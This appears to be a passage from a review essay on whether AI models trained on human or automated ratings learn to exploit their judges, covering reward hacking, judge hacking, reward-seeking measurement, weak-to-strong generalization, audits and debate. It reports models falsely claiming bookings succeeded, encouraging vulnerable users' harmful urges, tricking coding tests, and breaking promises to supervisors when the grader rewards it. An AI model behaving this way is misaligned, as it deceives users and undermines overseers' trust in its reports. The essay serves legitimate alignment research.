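The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been safety-trained, and used other language models to play the users. In one setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs. In another, they asked an assistant to book travel. The remaining settings covered advice about risky choices and questions about politics. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model on the users' ratings and repeated the process.

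When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. In the travel setting, the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, and the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. This resembles the hidden installation failure that Lang and colleagues analysed. On political questions, the model inferred the user's opinion from the wording and agreed with it, however extreme. This is close to Karnofsky's example of an answer that matches the judge's existing view.

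The most informative test, in the therapy setting, mixed two kinds of users. A few rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their harmful urges, and the rest rewarded sensible advice. Each conversation began with a description hinting that the user either depended on the chatbot or thought independently. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users' urges and to advise the others sensibly.

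Suppose 98 users like sensible advice and 2 like encouragement, and each gives one point for the kind of reply they like and nothing for the other kind. Giving everyone sensible advice scores 98, while encouraging everyone scores only 2. A model can score 100 only by identifying which kind of user it is talking to. The gain is small, as in the earlier example of a judge who errs on five questions, but training still produced this behaviour.

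This conditional behaviour is closer to the judge-modelling rule than a general habit of flattery is, because the reply depends on information about the person who will rate it. It also shows that a system can behave well with almost everyone and still exploit its judges' weaknesses. When 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

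Still, the model only had to separate two kinds of user. A rule such as "encourage people whose description suggests dependence" would be enough, and the model could follow it without representing what those people believe. Williams and colleagues found that the effect persisted when the descriptions differed in other ways and did not say that anyone was gullible. The model may therefore have learned to use any cue that predicted reward, without representing why the cue predicted it.

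The researchers also asked the trained model to reason privately before replying. It almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, and it was often willing to manipulate people, supposedly for their own benefit. A model's written reasoning may not match the computation that produces its answer, so we can't tell from this reasoning how the model chose its advice.

Real users would be harder to predict than simulated ones. With paid raters, the model usually has no information about the individual who will rate it, so it can learn what works on raters in general but can't target one person's blind spots. Targeting becomes possible when users rate their own conversations, as they did here.

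### Does exploitation grow with capability?

Karnofsky limits his claim to highly capable systems, which suggests that larger models, or those with more training, would exploit a faulty judge more. Early support came from agents trained on a badly chosen reward formula instead of a judge's approval. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested nine such formulas in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, blood-sugar control and an Atari game.

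With five of the formulas, larger agents did worse on the true goal, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden. For example, one formula rewarded high average speed on a road, while the true goal was a short average commute. Smaller agents steered a car onto the motorway, which slowed the traffic slightly. Above a certain size, agents stopped the car on the slip road instead, so the other cars kept moving fast while the passengers in the stopped car were stuck.

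The other four formulas produced no such drop. In one version of the Atari game, larger agents flew better, which raised both the reward they trained on and the true score. Whether greater capability does harm therefore depends on how much the faulty reward and the true goal conflict at the level the agent can reach.

Language models trained on faulty coding tests show a similar threshold. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, rewarded models for passing an incomplete set of tests that they could trick in three ways. One trick was to return an object that claims to equal anything the test compares it with. At the end of training, the share of solutions that passed these tests but failed a complete set was:

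| Model size | Share of exploits |
|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 8% |
| 7 billion | 48% |
| 14 billion | 65% |

Exploitation also took time to appear. The 14-billion-parameter model's true success rate rose until about step 100 and then fell from 49% to 12%, and frequent exploitation began around step 164. The smallest model may have been unable to understand the tests, or it may never have produced a trick that worked. The threshold alone isn't enough to tell which.

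Other recent experiments found no effect of size. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models at Scale AI to answer medical and science questions. A judge model checked each answer against a list of criteria and gave credit for every criterion it considered met. At regular intervals, the researchers asked three stronger models whether the trained model deserved the credits it had newly received. They counted a credit as undeserved only if all three rejected it.

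With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the share of new credits on medical questions that were undeserved rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% and showed no upward trend. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge experiment with models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. All three started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so the largest model exploited the judge no more than the smallest did. They ran each configuration only once, so chance differences between runs could hide a modest effect of size.

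In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) varied both the trained model and the judge, using school maths problems and judges that had no answer key. Across 12 pairings, accuracy never rose by more than about 4 percentage points on average, while the judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. In the most extreme case, the judge ended up accepting nearly every answer from a model whose accuracy had fallen from 33% to 2%.

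When Wang rewarded true correctness instead, the larger of the two trained models gained 5.4 points. The smaller model's gain of 2.2 points was within the noise, so its flat accuracy may partly reflect a training run too short to improve it much under any reward.

Wang measured how many training steps passed before the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers had risen 30% of the way from its starting level to 100%:

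| Judge | Trained model with 0.5 billion parameters | Trained model with 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 14.0 steps | 17.0 steps |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 17.4 steps | 22.5 steps |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 18.7 steps | 34.4 steps |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 49.4 steps | 44.8 steps |

The larger model was slower to fool three of the four judges, although some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. With a threshold of 50%, the larger model fooled the strongest judge about twice as fast as the smaller one. Wang gives this result little weight because that judge's errors levelled off just below the threshold.

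The judge made a clearer difference, with larger judges in each model family accepting fewer wrong answers by the end. The ratio of the judge's size to the trained model's size predicted less. A 3-billion-parameter judge reached the 30% threshold 2.6 times sooner than a 7-billion-parameter judge, even though it was 6.3 times the size of the model it rated and the larger judge was only 4.9 times the size of its model. Wang also cites a 2023 result by Leo Gao and colleagues, in which a 6-billion-parameter model exploited a reward model about as much as a 1.2-billion-parameter model did. Gao's team noted that this contradicted some of their other findings.

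In creative writing, the quality of a trained model's stories depended on the kind of judge as well as its size. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the preferences of two kinds of judge, one that reasons before its verdict and one that answers directly. They measured quality with a larger evaluator model, trained to predict which stories Reddit users had voted for. On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the evaluator more often than the direct judges did. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, models trained on a direct judge reached a higher peak quality. With a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, a model of the same size peaked at a rating of 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. Models trained on larger direct judges wrote better stories, even when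 the judge was larger than the model, while size had a less regular effect among reasoning judges. The evaluator can also make mistakes, and stories have no correct answers, so these results are evidence about how models exploit a judge's taste more than about whether they tell the truth.

Comparing related models isolates the effect of training better than comparing unrelated ones. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports exploit rates on the same tool-use tasks of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a sibling model trained with reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that cites these figures, calls them suggestive and warns against inferring a general effect of size from exploit rates across models.

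The evidence for an effect of training is therefore more consistent than the evidence for an effect of model size, possibly because more capable models are also better at the honest task. A model that solves more problems correctly has less to gain from misleading its judge, which can offset its greater skill at misleading. This advantage disappears on questions where the judge rejects the correct answer, and those questions matter most in Karnofsky's argument. Most of these experiments instead reward wrong answers that the judge fails to catch. They also used models far smaller than today's strongest systems, so they can't rule out an effect of size that appears only in more capable models.

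### Style without a model of the judge

The main limit of this evidence is that a model can learn to mislead its judge without representing the judge. Training might reinforce confident wording, long answers and neat arguments because judges often approve of them. The model would then have learned a style of writing without learning to predict what anyone will believe.

Much of what Wen and colleagues saw fits this description. After training, the question-answering model invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and its arguments for wrong answers contained fewer contradictions. The programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions, which made errors harder to find. Its wrong programs often passed all the tests the human judges wrote, so the researchers suggest it may have learned to predict those tests. But people mostly write simple tests, and training had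 rewarded the model for passing simple tests, so a general habit of handling easy cases would explain this equally well.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that a model can score higher by adding material to its answers, even when the judge applies its criteria well. About 90% of the weight in their lists of criteria was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Training with the stronger judge produced longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were wrong. On medical questions, strong models that compared answers without the list preferred the original model's answer 78.4% of the time and rated the trained model lower for factual correctness. A model could learn to add material without learning anything about the judge's beliefs.

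Researchers have also tested whether the learned behaviour works on new judges, as a general style should. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, a 2025 paper, reports that models trained to persuade a single listener, Llama 3.1 8B, also became more persuasive to Qwen and Mistral models not used in the training.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found the same with wrong answers to maths problems. The reward was the lowest score from three judges, so an answer had to satisfy all of them. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while true accuracy did not change. A fourth judge, never used for reward, also accepted more wrong answers, with the share rising from 56% to 85%. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained with judges that reason step by step learned to produce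 adversarial outputs, which also scored well with other strong judges.

Some of what the models learned in Wang's experiment was specific to one judge. Wrong answers that fooled the two larger Qwen judges partly fooled a Llama judge too, but those that fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled it.

These results alone can't distinguish style from judge-modelling. A system that predicted what judges in general will accept would also succeed with new judges, because judges share many weaknesses. Failure to transfer is just as ambiguous, since a model can learn a trick that works on one judge without representing why it works.

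Wen and colleagues also applied a probe to the hidden states of their programming model, which had been trained for approval. The probe did little better than guessing at detecting bad programs, although a similar probe had detected them almost perfectly in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. This result would be expected if the misleading programs came from habit, but the model could also represent the deception in a form the probe missed.

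Williams and colleagues' result is harder to explain by style alone, because no single style gets the most approval from both kinds of user. Beigi and colleagues also report that their model could predict what the faulty tests would accept long before it began exploiting them regularly. But the grader was a program, so the model had no human beliefs to predict.

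## Tests of which rule a model has learned

A model that wins more approval without becoming more accurate may have learned to predict its judge, or it may have picked up habits that judges happen to like. More ordinary answers won't show which, because an honest model and a judge-modelling one give the same answers wherever the judge is right. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* compares this to a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of the signs of disease. Its outputs looked correct as long as hospital and disease were correlated.

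An experimenter has to create cases where the rules predict different behaviour. One way is to use questions where the judge is wrong and the model knows the right answer. Another is to keep the same questions and change what the model believes about the judge.

| What the model has learned | Its answer where the judge is wrong | Effect of a new belief about what the judge rewards |
|---|---|---|
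| To tell the truth | The true one | None |
| Habits that judges tend to like | Often the judge's | None |
| To predict the judge | The judge's | The answer follows the belief |

Asking questions that the judge gets wrong can rule out honesty, but it can't show whether a model has a habit of giving pleasing answers or is predicting the judge's response. A sincere model that has absorbed the judge's misconception would also repeat the error. Changing the judge's belief is the better test, if the experimenter can do so without changing anything else.

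### Changing what the model believes about its grader

In a July 2026 study, Axel Højmark, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI measured reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs.

The obvious method is to state the new fact in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues avoided this because the facts were false and often implausible, so a model reading them in a prompt would probably not believe them. A capable model may also recognise such a statement as a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 did so and wrote code in the style that users preferred. They instead changed beliefs through training:

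1. They described a fictional world in which, for instance, the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones.
2. A language model expanded the facts of this world into thousands of documents, such as blog posts, internal memos and news articles. There were about 4,600 for each party's preference.
3. They trained a copy of the model under study to predict the text of these documents.
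4. They trained another copy on documents in which the two preferences were the other way round, and gave both copies the same tasks.

The documents say what each party rewards but never show an AI acting on it, because the model might then have copied the behaviour.

An earlier version of the method, which changed only one party's preference, failed. One model, already trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from its documents that European law favoured a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must endorse European law, and adopted the style. In the same way, a model that wants to help users might adopt the grader's style because it assumes that users like it too. Setting the two parties against each other removes this explanation. The result is a gap between two rates:

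gap = (rate of a behaviour when the grader favours it and the other party opposes it) − (rate when the preferences are swapped)

The gap is positive if the model sides with the grader, negative if it sides with the other party, and zero if it ignores both.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights: one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps pointed to the party each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the gaps for the version trained to please users pointed slightly toward the grader instead. The researchers attribute this to how weakly that version had learned its preference, which is plausible but leaves some doubt about the method.

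They then applied it to four versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The tests used three harmless choices of coding style, such as the kind of quotation mark, across 14 sets of tasks. On average, later versions sided more with the grader, whether it conflicted with the users, the leadership or European law. This increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two. In conflicts that did not involve the grader, behaviour changed comparatively little between versions, so the increase was not simply due to later versions absorbing the documents better.

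Choosing a style of quotation marks is neither honest nor dishonest, so the researchers also tested honesty directly. A supervisor made the model promise not to use a certain file-editing tool, and the model then had to choose between keeping the promise and finishing its coding task. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the leadership wanted honesty, and the other said the reverse.

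| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model committed to honesty would keep its promise in both cases. The late version mostly kept its promise when the grader rewarded honesty, even though its documents said that leadership wanted the task finished. The difference also widened in a second test, where the model could falsify a report to regulators.

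The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. Learning that the grader rewarded finished tasks therefore changed little, and nearly all the effect came from learning the opposite. The model may already have expected its grader to reward finished tasks, but the experiment did not test that. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general.

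They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the test files. With the same documents about coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models had apparently learned something broader than that one way of cheating.

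The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run, and vigji failed to reproduce the effect in a different model. That failure is hard to interpret because a model may show no gap if it did not adopt the new belief. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before the new beliefs reliably affected behaviour. The tasks were also mostly short pieces of programming.

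The more important limit for the argument about fallible judges is that the documents described an automated grader and stated its preferences outright. The late version of o3 acted on what it had read, which is an essential part of the judge-modelling rule, but it did not have to work out what a person mistakenly believes.

Researchers can instead intervene on the model's internal representation of the grader. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found such a representation in its model Claude Fable 5. Steering the model away from it changed the model's behaviour and lowered the reward it earned in training.

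### Telling a model about its judge's flaws

Samuel Marks and colleagues had used synthetic documents in a similar way in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), to teach a model about the biases of reward models. Højmark and colleagues describe the result as generalisation because the model then behaved as its new beliefs implied. It exploited biases it had not been trained to exploit as well as those it had.

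If the model had learned only a collection of separately rewarded habits, it would not have exploited a bias it was never rewarded for exploiting, so it must have used what it believed about its judge. But the researchers supplied that knowledge. The experiment shows that a model can act on a description of its judge's flaws, but not whether it would have discovered those flaws from ratings alone.

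Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, gave a model knowledge of its judge in a simpler form. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Each problem came with a label giving the judge's suggestibility, a number s between 0.5 and 1.5. When the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and s points for agreeing.

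If all values of s are equally likely, a model that always corrects the user and a model that always agrees both average 1 point on these problems. A model that reads the label and corrects the user only when s is below 1 averages 1.125 points. So this training rewards attention to the judge, and on average favours neither honesty nor flattery.

The researchers then tested the model with a label for a judge who was not suggestible at all, a value outside the training range. False agreement averaged 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for models trained without labels and 47.6% for models whose labels were shuffled. Six of the nine training runs learned to use the label, and the other three continued to flatter. The successful runs show that a model can learn a rule that takes the judge as an input and apply it to a kind of judge that was absent from training. Harris and colleagues wanted to use this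 to make models more honest by describing an ideal judge to them after training.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's mistakes

The main experimental support for the simplicity objection comes from a different design, in which the judge is a weaker model and the strong model learns directly from its labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, developed it at OpenAI as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. It has three steps:

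1. Train a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. It gets some of them wrong.
2. Train a larger model, the student, on the small model's labels alone.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it can do.

The measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

share recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy)

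If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the copy trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the copy. A student that predicted its supervisor perfectly would repeat every error and recover none of the gap. One might expect this result, since training pushes the student only towards the supervisor's labels.

In fact, students almost always did better than their supervisors. How much better depended on the task:

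| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when student and supervisor were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10% |

The results were weakest on predicting people's preferences, the task closest to training on ratings. On the language questions, Burns and colleagues greatly improved the results by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when these contradicted the supervisor's. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share from about 25% to nearly 80%.

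Students still copied some of the supervisor's mistakes, because in many cases they agreed with it more often than it was right. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, for example, the student must be repeating at least a third of its errors. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to fit them. Karnofsky's argument would suggest the opposite, since a more capable learner should be better at predicting its judge.

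Accuracy also depended on the length of training. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the training examples once. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 15 more percentage points of the gap on the language questions and about 5 more on people's preferences. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data this kind of training should end in perfect imitation, which agrees with Christiano's claim about endless ratings.

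A model can copy its supervisor's errors in its answers while still representing the truth internally. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear probe trained on correct labels was 72% accurate on the original large model. After the model had learned from the weak supervisor's faulty labels, a new probe of the same kind was 78% accurate, which was higher than the accuracy of the model's own answers. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Learning from the faulty labels had made the truth easier to find inside the network.

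### Errors that are easy to copy

These results would strongly support the objection if people made errors like a small language model's. Burns and colleagues tested how much the kind of error matters by holding the supervisor's accuracy fixed and changing which examples it got wrong.

In one experiment, the supervisor used a subset of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's predictions exactly. The student barely improved on the supervisor. When the researchers instead introduced the same number of errors at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that the student could reproduce, the student removed the random errors but kept the supervisor's own, ending close to the supervisor's original accuracy.

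The researchers also made imitation trivial by adding the supervisor's verdict to each question, phrased as someone's opinion. On the language questions, the average share of the gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. Even with the reward for confidence, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046. A chatbot is in much the same position when its user has just stated a view, because its judge's belief is in the prompt.

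Burns and colleagues regard this as a major limit on their main results. Their students had not learned to imitate small language models before the experiment, so predicting the supervisor was hard. Future systems that learn from human text will probably find a human judge much easier to imitate.

The students had also been trained on a great deal of accurate human writing, which may have made the right answers artificially easy to draw out. A test with images suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. The student was a vision model previously trained without any labels, and its supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. The student reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when it learned from correct labels, so it recovered about 41% of the gap.

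Later theory helps to explain why the kind of error matters so much. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes an earlier framework in which students surpass their supervisors when they are unable to fit the supervisors' mistakes. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make this exact for students that can learn only a limited family of functions by linear methods. Errors in this setting are squared distances from the truth. In the simplest case

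student's error = error that remains even with correct labels + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent

The student filters out the rest of the supervisor's error. Li and Cai give an example with two cases, in both of which the supervisors' average error is 5. The student's error is 3 if the largest errors lie outside what it can represent, and 6 if they lie inside. Supervisors with the same average error can therefore produce a student that is better or worse than they are, depending on which of their errors it can learn.

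On this account, the student's limitations keep it from copying errors in its labels, so a more capable student could copy more of them. In the original experiments, however, larger students copied fewer. Both could be true if larger language models also represent the truth more clearly, which would make it easier to learn than the errors. The theory doesn't account for this possibility because it holds the student's features fixed.

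Li and Cai also prove that nobody can tell from the supervisors' labels alone whether training on them will help. They construct two situations in which the supervisors' labels and the resulting students are identical but the truth differs. A student trained on one of the supervisors does better than that supervisor in one situation and worse in the other. An experimenter needs some answers from an independent source to find out which situation applies.

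Other follow-ups suggest that students may only delay learning their supervisors' errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the usual explanations for the effect: the student may have greater capacity than its teacher, heavier regularisation (a penalty that discourages it from fitting every detail), or too little training to absorb all the teacher's errors. In the last case, more training would remove the protection. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) accordingly warns against training the strong model too long.

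Systematic errors that nobody designed can also do more damage than random ones. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), researchers trained a small network to add numbers of up to 10 digits, then trained it for eight rounds on its own answers to longer sums. Models trained on these answers did worse than models trained on labels of comparable accuracy with random errors. The network could correct random mistakes but tended to reinforce its own. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) extends the theory of weak-to-strong generalization to supervisors with systematic biases, such as those that arise when one demographic group is rare in the data. As a remedy, it proposes retraining the student on the examples where the student is most confident.

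### Learning who wrote the example

The experiments with weak supervisors tested whether a model copies a judge's errors, while older work tested whether information about the people behind the data helps a model at all. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, used three sets of language questions and knew which paid worker had written each example. They trained BERT, an early language model, with and without a code identifying the writer.

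| Dataset | Accuracy without the writer's identity | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (84 writers) | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA (132 writers) | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MNLI (380 writers) | 82.9% | 84.5% |

The difference for CommonsenseQA is small enough to be due to chance, but the other two differences are not. So training on these data somewhat rewards a model for learning about the writer.

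A model may not need a code identifying the writer, because it can often recognise the writer from the text. Geva and colleagues trained BERT to do this. For the five most productive CommonsenseQA writers, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect. On MNLI it scored below 0.5.

The researchers also held back all the examples by certain writers and tested BERT on those. On OpenBookQA, accuracy for groups of unfamiliar writers was up to 23 percentage points lower than on randomly selected examples. To check whether those examples were simply harder, the researchers took the most productive writers one at a time and moved a small share of each writer's examples into the training data. Accuracy on the rest rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the problem was BERT's unfamiliarity with the writer. On MNLI, which is much larger and less dominated by a few people,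 accuracy barely changed.

This is evidence that a network will use traits of particular people when that improves its predictions. The evidence about judges is indirect, because these workers wrote questions rather than rating answers. BERT could improve its predictions by using a writer's favourite phrases, without representing anything the writer believed.

Later work has modelled people who label or rate text, with mixed results. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reviews models that predict how particular people will label a text, and cites a 2023 study in which adding information about the annotator did not improve predictions over using the text alone. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) treats differences between annotators as a lasting pattern that a model can learn. One of its methods trains a separate set of adjustments to a language model for each annotator, so that the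 model reproduces that person's labels and explanations. As in the work with synthetic documents, the researchers tell the model whom to imitate.

### Why the results disagree

Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, while later versions of o3 focused more on their grader. These findings do not directly contradict each other, because model size and length of training are different things, but they suggest opposite trends as systems become more capable.

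The kind of error alone can produce this difference. Burns and colleagues wrote the supervisor's verdict into the question while keeping the training method and the supervisor's accuracy the same, and almost all of the student's advantage disappeared. In Harris and colleagues' interpretation of the results, a strong model can correct scattered errors because the intended behaviour is the simpler fit to the labels, but it copies errors such as flattery because one short rule accounts for many of the ratings.

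An experiment by Burns and colleagues is consistent with this. Before training the student on weak labels for people's preferences, they trained it to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which replies people had preferred. This increased the share of the gap recovered by about 10 to 20 percentage points, possibly because it made the relevant qualities of a reply easier to represent. What the student learns may depend on whether the truth or the judge's opinion is easier for it to find. A human judge's opinion could be very easy to find. Canavan and colleagues found that most of the methods they tested had trouble ignoring a character's agreement, but they did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods.

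The training method also matters. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025), researchers obtained unreliable data from small language models and from people working under time limits. A model trained to copy unreliable example answers became more reliable than the examples. The researchers then trained it further with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair. This method failed when the comparisons were also unreliable. Using the feedback to improve the example answers, then training on the improved answers, worked better.

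This may help explain why training on approval produced misleading answers in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, while copying a weak supervisor's labels often improved accuracy. Reinforcement learning also lets a model find new answers that exploit the judge, which a student copying fixed labels cannot do. The o3 run also covered many kinds of task, while each student learned only one. If van der Weij and colleagues are right, that variety should favour reward-seeking.

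The results are more consistent about how models change during training. Students with much weaker supervisors often became more accurate before they began to fit the supervisors' errors, and the late version of o3 depended on its grader far more than the early one did. Both results fit a learner that begins to model its judge only after long training. But none of these experiments trained one model on the same human errors by both methods while varying how much it knew about the people who made them, so it is still unknown how much the method, the errors and the model's knowledge of its judge each matter.

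## Experiments that change the judge or the training

If a system learns to model its judge because that scores better than telling the truth, developers should be able to make honesty more likely by shrinking the difference in score. Wherever the judge still makes predictable errors, honest answers should still score worse than answers that exploit them. Several proposed remedies test this prediction by changing the scores, for instance by giving the judge help. Others leave the scores alone and start the system from a point where it rarely tries answers that exploit the judge. A remedy may also do neither and only improve behaviour on the developers' own tests.

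### Audits and panels

In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, Karnofsky suggests changing the scores by having a panel audit every hundredth answer. Suppose the system gets one point for an answer he accepts, and the panel overrules him on the answers it checks. On a question where he is wrong and the panel is right, a false answer that pleases him gets the point 99 times in 100 and is penalized the other time. The true answer gets a point only when the panel checks it. The false answer therefore has the lower average score once the penalty exceeds 98 points. Developers can set a penalty that large, so even rare audits can make lies that the panel would catch score worse than the truth.

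No penalty helps on questions where the panel shares the judge's error, because the false answer earns its point whether or not the panel checks it. If the panel shares one of the judge's five errors in the earlier example of 100 questions, the score gap falls from five points to one, which moves the crossover in the earlier table from about 35,000 examples to about 124,000. A harsh penalty also makes the panel's mistakes more harmful, since it applies to any true answer that Karnofsky accepts and the panel rejects.

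Karnofsky replies that the panel becomes the new judge. He compares the developer to an employer who wants to reward work that helps the company but can reward only work that seems to help. This may be good enough with employees who aren't very creative, but it gives skilled deceivers the wrong incentive. He also worries that penalizing the deception people catch would teach a system to avoid only deception they might notice.

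In a more ambitious scheme that Cotra considers in *Appendices*, a system answers questions for people who believe the Earth is flat, while better-informed people judge whether it was honest. Developers could repeat this at many levels, with sixth-graders rating conversations with third-graders, ninth-graders rating conversations with sixth-graders, and so on. They would hope the system learns to be honest in case someone better informed is watching. Cotra expects a capable system to realise that the levels stop somewhere, and to act as if the best available judges were rating it every time. In her example of the medieval Church, complete honesty would still not have been the best strategy even if the brightest scholars of the age had been the judges.

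Her reasoning implies that, under any scheme of this kind, an honest system can at best match the score of one that predicts its judges perfectly. The perfect predictor can tell the truth whenever the truth scores best, so the two tie only if developers have removed every opportunity to score higher by lying. An honest system can outscore one that predicts its judges badly, because the bad predictor loses points by telling lies that fail.

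Two experiments described earlier support both halves of the prediction. When Mahmoud and colleagues used a stronger judge, undeserved credits on medical questions stopped increasing. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* in effect used a panel of three judges, but wrong answers that fooled all three still became much more common.

### Narrowing the gap without better judges

A reader of Cotra's essay suggested that a cleverer way of allocating reward might let an honest system score close to the maximum, even with the same judges.

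One of the reader's ideas was to train only on questions whose answers the judges are extremely sure of. The reader acknowledged that the system would then get no training on subjects where people are uncertain. Judges can also be sure of a wrong answer. Karnofsky's imagined mistake concerned his own published conclusion, so a filter based on his confidence might well have kept that question. Even if the filter removed every error, a system that models its judge would still score as well as one that tells the truth.

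The reader's other idea was to judge answers in large sets. Suppose a judge is 90% sure of its answer to each of 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions, and is well calibrated, so about 100 of its answers are wrong. If the reward for each answer rises with the probability the judge gives it, a system does best by always giving the judge's preferred answer, even when it is false. But by the judge's own probabilities, the chance that all 1,000 preferred answers are true is less than one in 10^45. A system that always agrees is therefore almost certainly not reporting the facts, and the judge can penalise the whole set. An honest system would pass because it would disagree with the judge about 100 times.

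A system that disagreed on 100 questions picked at random would also pass. It would earn about as much as the honest system, so the test removes honesty's disadvantage but gives it roughly no advantage. The test also depends on the judge's calibration. If the answers that the judge is 90% sure of are right only 70% of the time, an honest system disagrees about 300 times and fails. The reader recognised this problem and called the scenario unrealistic, but did not think that finding a scheme that worked with real people was obviously impossible.

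Cotra agreed. She explained that she had meant only that the gap is large when developers make a naive effort, and she added suggestions of her own:

- giving judges AI assistants, or having AI systems debate in front of them
- finding out which patterns of argument convince people of true things more than false ones, and training debaters to use those
- putting the same question to different versions of a system and comparing the answers

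She expected such methods to narrow the gap but probably not close it. She thought they might lead training to favour honesty overall if combined with advances in interpretability or the right kind of regularisation.

This concession is important because a simpler honest rule can win even if the gap doesn't reach zero, as long as training ends before the crossover. The exchange contains no measurements, so it doesn't show how far developers could shrink the gap.

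### Debate

Debate is the most thoroughly tested of Cotra's suggestions. Two AI models argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. Supporters hope each debater will expose the other's false claims, so that lies the judge would have missed alone no longer help a debater win. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer.

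In *Appendices*, Cotra gave several reasons to doubt debate. It is supposed to break a hard question down into ones that any judge would get right, such as whether ice floats in water. As far as she knew, nobody had shown how to do this for a question like whether an action is honest and harmless. The only systematic study she knew of, which used people in place of models, had concluded that dishonest debaters often have a winning strategy. She added that acquiring knowledge may be much easier than explaining it to a person, in which case developers would be tempted to skip the debate.

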